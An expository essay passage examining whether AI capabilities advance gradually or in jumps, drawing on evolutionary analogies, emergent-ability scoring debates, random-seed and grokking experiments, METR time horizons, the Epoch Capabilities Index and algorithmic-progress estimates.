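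How developers train a model may affect how well it tolerates later changes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger learning rates during the original training leave a model in a flatter region of the error surface, where later training or random noise does less damage. Small random changes can therefore adapt a large model, but only after gradient descent has trained it. Gan and Isola found that small and untrained models still need a directed search.

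### Designs that don't work yet

Unlike a lineage, researchers can keep a faulty design while they look for the fault, since storing a program costs almost nothing. They can also combine two changes that would each do harm alone, which a population can usually manage only by luck. A temporary setback can be worthwhile even within a single training run. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate partway through training models of 22 million and 130 million parameters, the error could rise at first and still end lower than it otherwise would have.

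This freedom has limits, because training a large model is expensive and investors eventually want results. Byrnes expects programmers to run small tests as they improve a slow learning algorithm. If a new idea fails in a small model, they may never try it in a large one, even if it would have worked there. An idea then has to show some promise at each stage to reach the next, much as evolution needs useful intermediates.

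But researchers can test large changes at a small scale. They can try a completely new architecture in a miniature network and then build it at full size, and the result may differ far more from the company's previous system than any animal does from its parents. The miniature versions might still give some warning if they already show the abilities that matter.

### What happens when researchers remove a part

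Spiro (2026) made the one large attempt so far to measure how much better engineers' changes are than mutations. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* compiles 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of an AI system and measure the effect on performance. Removing a component harmed performance in 68 per cent of 568 cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. Smaller changes, such as adjusting a setting, harmed performance in only 51 per cent of 213 cases.

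In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations help. But the pattern looked similar, with many changes of modest effect and a few that did severe damage. Once Spiro adjusted for scale, the closest matches in shape were fruit flies and yeast. Spiro concludes that foresight makes helpful changes more common, but that the landscape determines the shape of the distribution, which would be much the same under any kind of search.

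That would be an important result, but ablations measure foresight poorly. Researchers usually remove a part to show that the system needs it. The 13 per cent is the proportion of removals that improved a published system, which is weak evidence of how often new ideas work. Researchers also choose which tests to publish, and they have an incentive to include tests where removing their own invention made the system worse. Most failed designs never appear in papers.

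The 13 per cent figure has another problem. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the changes in the hand-collected group helped, compared with 15.3 per cent in the extracted group. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected group containing only removals, while the extracted group also included substitutions. But the 13 per cent figure covers only removals, so if all 140 hand-collected cases were removals that didn't help, about 17 per cent of the 428 extracted removals must have helped. The two groups of papers may have been very different, or the language model may have misread some results, for example by recording a higher error rate as an improvement.

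The biological evidence is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Spiro had individual measurements for only two of the biological systems, a virus and a bacterial gene, and generated artificial samples for the others from published summaries. The 1 to 6 per cent range doesn't depend on those samples, but most of the similarity in shape does. Spiro also acknowledges that errors deliberately introduced into ordinary software produce a similarly lopsided distribution, so the shape could be typical of anything with many interdependent parts.

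The study supports a more modest conclusion, which is that removing a part from a working AI system usually makes it worse, as one would expect if its parts have to fit together. We can't infer from it how large a change engineers can make when they are trying to improve a system.

### Ideas that pass between projects

Most animals can inherit improvements only from their own ancestors. The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* points out that bacteria can also take up pieces of DNA that already worked in other bacteria. AI researchers routinely reuse ideas that worked for others in a similar way. Spiro lists 14 features of AI architectures that different groups invented three to five times each, but notes that the inventions may not have been fully independent because researchers read work from other fields.

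Copying lets a project change a great deal at once. A company that is behind can adopt a new architecture, along with other people's improvements to it, in a single model. This is a little like the ancient cell acquiring bacteria that could already use oxygen. The change may be a jump for the company, but it is not one for the field, where the parts had been improving for years.

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent. He attributed the difference to China importing knowledge that others had already produced. If AI projects copy one another just as freely, each will have many more ideas to combine, so copying could make the leader's next step larger even while it helps the others catch up. Projects that keep their methods secret are more like separate species in this respect.

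### How far to look for a better design

Designers can take long steps, but whether they should depends on how good their current design is. Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (1998), in *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, found that a firm with a poor or average production method should try very different ones, while a firm with a good method should try similar ones. Kauffman and Levin had suggested much the same about bicycles, but the later model also includes the cost of searching and the degree to which parts of a design depend on one another. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, distinguish dramatic innovations from minor improvements by how far from its current method the firm searched.

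A patent application by the same three researchers, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001), describes their simulations. A production method had 100 operations, each with two possible settings, and the distance between two methods was the number of settings that differed. They sampled 5,000 variants at every distance from a poor, an average and a good starting method, and asked which distance would be best for a firm that could try six variants. When each operation depended on one other, a firm with an average method did best by changing about 50 settings. When each depended on five others, the best number fell to about five, and with eleven it was lower still. A firm with a very good method did best by staying close to it in every case.

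A simplified calculation shows why. Measure a method's quality, z, in standard deviations above the average of all possible methods, and let ρ be the correlation between the quality of the current method and that of a variant. Variants have an average quality of ρz and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). About one in six will be at least one standard deviation above their own average, so the best of six tries should have a quality of roughly

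ρz + √(1 − ρ²)

The firm chooses ρ by deciding how far away to look, since more distant variants have less in common with the current method:

| Quality of the current method | Best correlation with the variants | Quality of the best of six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

A firm with an average method loses nothing, on average, by trying an unrelated one, but a firm with a very good method would lose most of its advantage, so it should try similar methods and expect smaller gains. When many operations depend on one another, changing even a few settings weakens the correlation between the old method's performance and the new one's, so the best size of change is smaller.

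The implications for AI depend on how present methods compare with undiscovered ones. Spiro's ablations suggest that the parts of existing systems fit together fairly well, but a system can be the best of its kind while a very different kind would be better. Byrnes thought in 2021 that future learning algorithms would improve on the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, as the transformer had improved on earlier ones. Erden's complaints that networks need too much data and overwrite what they have learned also suggest room for a much better method. If so, AI may still be at a stage where long steps are worth trying.

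The model probably underestimates how well engineers can do when they search far from an existing design, because its firm decides how far away to look and then picks variants at random. People can use what they learn from one attempt to choose the next. Morozov (2026), in *Space Exploration*, reports an experiment in which participants largely did this, changing how they searched according to how strongly the payoffs of similar options were related.

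Even so, Laursen (2012), reviewing research on innovation, notes that firms mostly search close to what they already do. Kauffman and colleagues mention two reasons: becoming competent in any technology takes a lot of effort, and distant searches are riskier. Both apply to AI companies. A company with the leading model has a lot to lose by abandoning its design, while one that is well behind has more reason to risk a different approach.

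## Can small changes in training produce sudden abilities?

A model's abilities need not grow in small steps just because gradient descent moves its parameters in very small steps, or because developers have made many models by training a larger version of the previous one. In biology, one copying error let Lenski's bacteria grow on citrate, and a slightly higher liability could give one of Wright's guinea pigs an extra toe. Language models sometimes seem to gain abilities just as suddenly, although part of this apparent suddenness comes from how researchers scored the tests.

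### Emergent abilities and how to score them

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training data and computing power, but some abilities don't follow this pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

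Such jumps made it hard to predict what further scaling would achieve. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective caused the failure, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, later did better than chance.

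Wei and colleagues realised that scoring might explain some of these jumps. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a nearly right answer. On six of the tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answer rose with size even among small models, whose scores barely changed. But many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where no answer is partly right.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explained most of the reported jumps. On one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. One was exact match, and the other gave full marks only if the model rated the right option most likely.

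They then scored the same answers differently. GPT-3's jump in adding four-digit numbers became a smooth improvement once they counted how many digits were wrong. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they measured the probability the model gave the right option, which weakens Wei and colleagues' point about such tests. They also made image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh enough score. But they did not claim that every jump was an illusion, and they couldn't test several of the models in the original reports because they were private.

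### A task of fifty steps

All-or-nothing scoring has such a large effect because the chances multiply. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is

success = pⁿ

For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Average number of mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of completing all 50 | Length at which the chance of success falls to half |
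|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 693 steps |

A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 45 of the 50 steps on average, so it would score well with partial credit, but it almost never completes the whole task. Raising per-step accuracy from 97 to 99 per cent nearly triples the chance of success.

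Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to the score on a short test, but makes the tasks a model can complete about ten times as long. They add that people are often paid for their time, so the length of task a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value.

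The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of these, with 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. The models became less reliable as they went along, partly because their earlier mistakes stayed in the record and made further ones more likely. When the researchers inserted false totals into that record, the models did even worse.

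Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. One version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. But models still struggle with length on more demanding work. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested recent models on writing programs that simulate chains of physical events. Two systems, based on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about a fifth as well on chains of 13 steps as on short ones.

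Real tasks also rarely have a fixed number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Recovering from mistakes makes success more likely than the formula predicts, while mistakes that lead to more mistakes make it less likely. The table therefore illustrates how steeply success can rise but does not forecast the results of any particular model.

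### When all-or-nothing is the right score

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei responded to the criticism by saying that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. Sanmi Koyejo and his coauthors thought a near miss deserved some credit. If someone asks for 100 plus 278, then 376 is a much better answer than −9.34.

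The appropriate score depends on what happens after a mistake. If a person checks each step of a 50-step task, a model with 90 per cent reliability gets about 45 steps right and leaves five to fix, so its usefulness grows smoothly as it improves. If nobody can find the mistakes, or one of them can't be undone, the user needs all 50 steps to be right. Raising the model's reliability on each step from 90 to 99 per cent then raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 61 per cent, which is a real jump in usefulness.

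Some tasks fall in between because success is easy to recognise and failure does little harm. Examples are writing a program that has to pass an automatic test and breaking into a computer system when the attacker can keep trying. At 90 per cent reliability per step, about 180 independent attempts at the 50-step task are as likely to produce at least one success as a single attempt at 99 per cent. An ordinary test could easily miss a dangerous ability of this kind, because a model that succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 100 trials.

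So a jump can be a product of the scoring and still matter a great deal to users. But it should be easier to predict than a jump inside the model, because anyone who measured reliability per step could have foreseen it. It is hard, though, to know what to measure. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to tell in advance which scores would change abruptly, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

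### Training the same network hundreds of times

Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remained even with continuous measures and single-step tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason that earlier studies had mostly missed because they trained only one network of each size. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing it produces another network with the same design and data but different random choices.

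Researchers trained 200 copies of a neural network at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups: those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and those that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from very low to very high once successes outnumbered failures.

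A researcher who trains one network of each size is in effect picking one copy at random each time. If the chance of success rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 per cent across four sizes, the results might well be two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second size and the third. In a similar experiment on counting, with 250 copies of each size, the researchers could find one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

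All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also recorded how badly each network did on its worst digit, a continuous measure, and the networks still fell into two groups.

They ran a cheaper version of the experiment on language models, because training a large one hundreds of times would cost too much. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final layers with random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

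| Share of test questions in the training data | Result across the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near zero |
| 10% | Some scored near zero, others at or above the 25% expected from guessing |
| Above 20% | All scored around or above 25% |

A score near zero meant the model had not learned to reply with one of the options, so much of this jump came from learning the format of the test rather than from knowing more. A model three times as large learned the format every time from the 10 per cent mixture.

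In two of the study's results, the chance of success did not rise smoothly as networks grew. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded at long addition, and successes appeared abruptly at three. Most copies did not succeed until the networks were much larger, so training only one network at each size would have suggested a higher minimum. In the counting experiment, widening the networks made success less likely over part of the range, then more likely again.

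### What changes at the moment of the jump

Seeds also affect when a network acquires a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to finish a sequence that the model had just seen in full. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. A model's probability of answering correctly stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

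The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. A model has many attention heads, each of which can pick out different information. To continue a repeated sequence, one head has to attend to the previous item and another has to locate where that item occurred before. Neither head is enough alone, just as some mutations are useful only in combination.

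Baherwani and colleagues confirmed this by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model saved just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so it already had nearly everything else it needed. In separate experiments on artificial puzzles, the networks made no progress for 10,000 training steps in the hardest cases. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right pattern, the networks began to learn almost immediately and improved smoothly.

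The models are small and the skills elementary, as Baherwani and colleagues say, and more advanced abilities may arise differently. Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on how often researchers check the model. For most of training, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart, so each jump could contain hundreds of small updates, just as many small evolutionary changes can occur between two layers of rock. Still, 1,000 steps is less than 1 per cent of the whole training run.

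### Grokking

Networks can also memorise their training examples long before they learn the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial arithmetic. Some went from chance to perfect accuracy on new problems well after they had memorised their training examples. The researchers named this delayed jump grokking.

The best-understood case is a small transformer that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers. It works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 is 7. There are only 12,769 possible sums, and a network can memorise the ones in its training data without learning to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the network did instead after grokking. It treated each number as a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations, and gave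 each possible answer c a score based on

cos(ω(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to be added and ω sets how fast the wave turns. The score is highest when c is the right answer. One slow wave would hardly separate the right answer from its neighbours. If the wave turns once around the circle, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. If it turns 20 times, the next number scores only 0.44, though some numbers farther away score nearly 1. The network adds several waves together, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

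Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They found that the network first memorised its examples. Then the parts that did the addition grew gradually, while its answers to new problems stayed poor because the memorised material interfered. Finally the memorised material faded and the score on new problems rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) emphasises that the necessary parts were there before the jump. The Avida programs likewise contained most of the instructions for EQU before they could perform it.

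Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that training a large language model differs from these experiments in many ways, including the amount of data and how often the model sees it. They find no evidence yet that the numerical results carry over to large language models.

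A measure that rises before an ability appears could warn of it, but Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all such evidence is retrospective in this way. A 2024 method from Snell and colleagues is a partial exception, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a lower level of general capability. They could then use the size of that shift to predict whether the ability would appear without the extra training in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

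### How close is the parallel with extra toes?

In the random-seed experiments, copies of a network share a design and training data and differ only by chance, much like Wright's inbred guinea pigs, only some of which grew the extra toe. In both cases, the share of individuals with the trait can rise gradually, even though most individuals either have it or lack it.

The parallel is weaker for jumps that come only from scoring. A toe is present or absent however biologists measure it, because the threshold is in the animal's development, but an addition test that gives no marks for a sum with one wrong digit creates the threshold itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a smoothly rising score can seem to jump when a test reports only whether the score has passed some value. It recommends checking whether the jump remains when the scoring is continuous or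 the questions are reworded, and looking for internal measures that change first. The skills that Baherwani and colleagues studied pass at least two of these checks, since they jumped on a continuous measure and the researchers found the attention patterns responsible.

Breeders see many animals, so they can watch the proportion with the toe increase. But a company usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't see how the odds of an ability have been changing. It could train many small models instead, but the chance of the ability appearing at one size is only a rough guide to the chance at another.

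### Whether single jumps add up

A model learns many skills, and if each arrives at its own time, the total can grow smoothly. Suppose 1,000 skills each appear suddenly, at random moments in training. About ten will appear in each 1 per cent of the run, usually within about three of that number, and the average score will rise in nearly a straight line. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, in which common skills come first and rarer ones later. This theory would explain how a model's overall error can fall smoothly while particular abilities jump. The results of Zhao and colleagues fit it, since their copies fell into separate groups on the test questions but not on ordinary text prediction.

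The timing seems scattered. Baherwani and colleagues found that models could suddenly learn even different examples of the same task at different points in training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study of large-scale training in which grokking happened at different times in different subjects.

A sudden improvement in many skills at once would require them to depend on the same missing part. Something like this happens on a modest scale. Early in training, language models form pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. In one set of models, these pairs formed between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion words or word fragments of training data. The models abruptly became much better at using information from earlier in a text, which helps with many tasks, but their overall error showed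 only a small bump. Learning to answer in the format of a multiple-choice test similarly raises scores in all 57 of the test's subjects at once.

Many tasks also depend on reliability. If it rose from 90 to 99 per cent per step across all kinds of work, the chance of completing any 50-step task would rise from under 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. But tasks vary in length, and the same improvement would raise the chance from 35 to 90 per cent for a ten-step task and leave it below 1 per cent for a 500-step task. Employers would therefore see longer and longer jobs become possible, rather than all jobs at once, though this would happen quickly if reliability improved quickly.

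Byrnes thinks models lack the ability to keep building on their own ideas without human work to imitate. This could be a much larger ingredient shared by many skills, in which case acquiring it might improve many kinds of research together. We can't use experiments on copying sequences and adding numbers to find out whether any such ingredient is missing, because a network that learns one of these skills usually gains little else.

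## Has measured AI progress been gradual?

A model can gain particular skills suddenly while its overall ability grows smoothly, so these sudden gains don't show how AI as a whole has progressed. Researchers have studied that question using long records of test results, and some have borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" to describe what they found. Their data show the timing of improvements much more clearly than the size.

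### Long waits between records

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. Their AI data covered 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. For each task, they put the attempts in order and noted which set a new record.

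The same patterns appeared in every domain. Most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next usually took. Records accumulated faster than they would if every attempt were an independent random draw, but more slowly than if every attempt had a constant chance of setting a record. Independent draws would produce about ten records on average in 10,000 attempts and only about twelve in 100,000. Kauffman and Levin found the same slowdown for long jumps. With a constant chance, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many records on average.

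Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which an innovator sometimes discards the whole design and draws a new one at random. Otherwise, the innovator keeps the best existing design, tries new versions of one part until it improves, then moves to the next. A long run of failures suggests that the current part is already very good, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. In the model, if 20 attempts have passed since the last record, there is about an even chance that the next record will take at least 20 more. Going from 10,000 attempts to 100,000 produces roughly eight times as many records.

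Yin and Wang credit the bursts to the interplay between radical redesigns and refinements. But their model's main predictions are the same however rare redesigns are, and they say these predictions hold even if redesigns never happen. The patterns therefore can't show that AI advanced through radical redesigns, because refinements alone could produce long pauses and clustered records, much as ordinary selection could produce the bursts in the fossil record.

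The waits also don't measure the size of a jump, because Yin and Wang recorded only whether an attempt beat the previous best. Suppose the first, second, third and fiftieth attempts at two different tests all set records. On one test the record scores are 60, 61, 62 and 63, and on the other they are 10, 11, 12 and 90. The waits are identical, but only the second test has a large jump. Yin and Wang also counted waits in attempts rather than time, so a pause of 47 attempts could have lasted ten years in a neglected subject or a week in a popular contest.

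### Components that improve in single years

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured the size of improvements, but in electronic components rather than AI. They used about 1.74 million product listings from two distributors and followed 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they tracked the level reached by only the top 1 per cent of each year's products, and counted an advance when that level beat its previous best by more than about 26 per cent. Of 63 runs of advances in consecutive years, 49 lasted a single year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 per cent of the total gain, on a scale where every doubling counts equally.

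Under steady growth, each year would have contributed a third of the gain. But M'Hamdi and Jeong's method favours uneven growth, because every window starts with a large gain. A component that improved by 20 per cent every year would more than double in four years without ever entering the sample. The figure also doesn't show that progress is unusually slow after a large gain. If each year had a one-in-five chance of bringing a gain of some fixed size, regardless of the year before, the first year of such windows would supply 81 per cent of the gain on average.

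Annual data also can't show the steps within a year. The catalogue would look the same whether engineers achieved a 26 per cent gain with one new design or with a dozen refinements in successive months. M'Hamdi and Jeong have good evidence that components improve unevenly from year to year, but we can infer little from it about how large a step engineers take at a time, and even less about AI.

### Does AI have punctuated equilibria?

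Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the biological term to AI. They divide AI's history since 1943 into five eras, separated by events such as a founding conference in 1956, an image-recognition breakthrough in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. They divide the current era into four epochs, also separated by events such as the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

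Baciak and colleagues picked these events by hand. Anyone can pick out memorable moments in a history of steady progress, so the list doesn't test whether there was any stasis between them.

They do propose a formal test, but it measures which AI systems people use, not what the systems can do. The test counts a fast enough rise in entropy as a transition. Entropy is low when nearly everyone uses one system and high when use is spread evenly over many. They leave fitting the test to real data for future work. The test could also miss an important change. If a new system's share of use grows from 10 to 90 per cent while the old one's falls from 90 to 10, entropy rises and then returns to where it began. One of their main examples is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model in January 2025, which upset the market's assumptions about cost but was not necessarily a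 jump in ability.

Their best evidence comes from other researchers, who found that the leading models began to improve faster around April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15 on an index that combines many tests. This supports the claim that AI progress has sped up. But the models were already gaining 8 points a year before then, so the earlier period was not one of stasis.

### What the overall measures show

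That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 15 points a year, that five-point gain is four months of progress. The new score was above the trend for models that reason before answering, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

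METR, a group that tests AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since then, or doubled every 3.6 months. Here too the growth rate changed, but there is no sign of a single large jump.

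The strongest models are now hard to place on this scale. METR warns that its tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later and had a horizon of about twelve. That gain equals nearly nine months of progress if horizons double every seven months, as METR once estimated, but only four and a half if they double every 3.6 months. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

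The time-horizon scale can also create jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A slight improvement in a model can therefore move its horizon through most of this range at once. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both changes are tenfold. The overall growth rate seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, though plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

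*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has units that always mean the same amount of improvement, so whether a model was a big leap depends partly on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecasts were 33 and 41 times too long. A jump on METR's tasks might therefore be much smaller, or come much later, in ordinary work.

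### A jump that one measure misses

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text after the first and usually longest stage of training. Measuring it requires no test questions, so nobody has to judge how hard they are. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a similar one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shows that loss fell over time at both companies, but points out that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, a second stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work.

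oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article that show how much this leaves out. The last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first two models have almost the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 15.5 points higher. If Anthropic's points are comparable with Epoch AI's, the gain equals almost two years of progress at the pace before April 2024, or one year at the pace since. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 130, so the gain over the best earlier model was somewhat smaller.

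This is the best candidate for a discontinuity in the recent public record. It came from a change in how developers trained their models, which fits the view that engineers can take larger steps than evolution. But it is far below the ten-year minimum in AI Impacts' historical count, and it did not show up in the loss.

### Did a few ideas do most of the work?

Better scores can come from more computing power or better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures progress in methods by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same ability. If last year's methods needed three times as much as this year's, methods have improved threefold.

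Estimates of the annual rate of progress vary widely. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* estimated it at about threefold for predicting text and about 4.5-fold for useful tasks. A discussion in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers figures of 16- to 26-fold for matching a score that an earlier model reached, but gives reasons why they may be too high.

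These estimates are less reliable because outsiders have to guess how much computing each company used. Kaplan wrote that better methods have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the field at the time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates have usually been too high, so anyone who relied on them would have credited computing power with gains that came from better methods. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

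Progress in methods could come from thousands of refinements or a few great ideas. The transformer is the strongest case for a great idea. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the results. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, an LSTM needed about six times as much computing to match a transformer. At 10¹⁷, it needed 28 times as much. Extrapolating to the computing used for the first transformers in 2017 gives 91 times.

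A 91-fold gain equals three years of progress at 4.5-fold a year, or about four years at threefold. Those rates come from a later period, so the transformer may have been further ahead of the trend at the time. But developers received the benefit gradually, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing, and they trained larger models over time. A large redesign can therefore have a gradual effect, unlike the small genetic change in the mouse experiment, which had a drastic one.

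*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* identifies one other large step. Until 2022, developers followed a mistaken rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, and correcting it brought a substantial gain. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested removing only six other innovations. They left out many that recent Chinese models use, such as splitting a network into hundreds of specialised parts and running only a few at a time.

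The objection is a good one, because a study that omits dozens of smaller innovations will exaggerate the share of the largest. Spiro's ablations don't correct for this, since they show how much a finished system depends on a part, not how much that part advanced the field. The transformer was probably a much larger improvement than the typical one, but it's uncertain whether it contributed more than all the smaller ones combined. Many of those may have appeared only because researchers had the transformer to refine.

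### The theorems of 2026

AI's results in mathematics look more like a leap than anything in these indexes. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a computer-checkable version. The same month, a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the system had the proof by the third day.

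Proving a theorem is an all-or-nothing test, like performing EQU in the Avida experiments. Steady improvement could therefore produce many results in a short time, especially if many famous problems are about equally hard for AI. Suppose their difficulty follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals six months of AI progress. A system that can solve 2 per cent of them will be able to solve half of them a year later at the same rate of improvement.

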